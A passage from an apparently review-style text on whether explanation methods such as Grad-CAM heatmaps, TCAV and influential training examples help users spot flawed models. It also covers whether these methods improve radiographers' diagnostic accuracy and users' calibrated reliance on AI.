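Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the displays was effective when users did not know about the cue. The ratings support a slightly weaker conclusion. SmoothGrad and TCAV raised some doubt about the flawed model, lowering these users' rating of it from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal model at 4. But a rating of 3 is only neutral and might not stop anyone from using the model. The influential training examples lowered both ratings to 3, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

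Only informed users with TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. TCAV users have to name a concept to test, so the method suits people who already have a suspicion. With the other displays, a suspicion mainly helps people decide what to examine. If most of the influential training examples for a tagged X-ray have the same tag, that points to the problem, but people without a suspicion have no reason to choose a tagged X-ray. The diagnosis of the doctor and nurse classifier also depended on suspecting gender.

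*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It uses an automatic measure to compare explanations from models with and without a misleading cue. People with only one model cannot make this comparison, and they may miss a difference that software can detect.

### Heatmaps on medical scans

Radiographers are trained to read X-rays, so they might use a heatmap better than lay people do. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first looked for fractures and other pathology without help, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The table gives their average accuracy at each stage.

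| Cases | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Pathology, radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

The heatmap did not improve average accuracy even when the AI was right. For patients with pathology, it significantly lowered the combined accuracy of students and radiographers, by about 8 points according to the paper's text but 4 according to a table. Students lost more accuracy than radiographers and said more often that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5% of the time against 14.3%). Experience may have helped radiographers ignore misleading heatmaps, but the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

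Two features of the design may have made the heatmaps less useful. Participants saw them before they knew the diagnosis, so they could not tell whether a bright region was evidence for or against a fracture. The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The study is therefore a good test of what happens when a clinic uses a weak system, but it provides less evidence about heatmaps from an accurate one.

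*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Over 2,736 readings, this would reduce the number of errors from about 90 to about 3.

The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement, because the radiologists always did the reading with Grad-CAM second. They might have read faster and made fewer mistakes the second time anyway. A third group of readings, repeated without heatmaps, would have shown how much practice contributed.

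Knowing the subject of an image may help people judge a heatmap in a different way from knowing how the heatmap was computed. A radiologist can check whether a marked region contains a tumour, which a machine learning researcher may not be able to do. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet photographs. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, no better than lay users, and the six who saw the nearest training images were right 76.7% of the time. The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference between them, but the results give no sign that understanding the method makes a heatmap more useful.

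### Confidence without accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well, either an occlusion heatmap or a rationale written by a language model. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time and paid them according to how many puzzles they solved.

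Participants' accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer but did not rise further when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanation always came last, so some of the extra confidence may have come from spending longer on the puzzle. But a heatmap that makes people more confident in an answer without making them more accurate could discourage them from checking further.

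People may also value explanations that do not help them much. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the tasks, but lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores.
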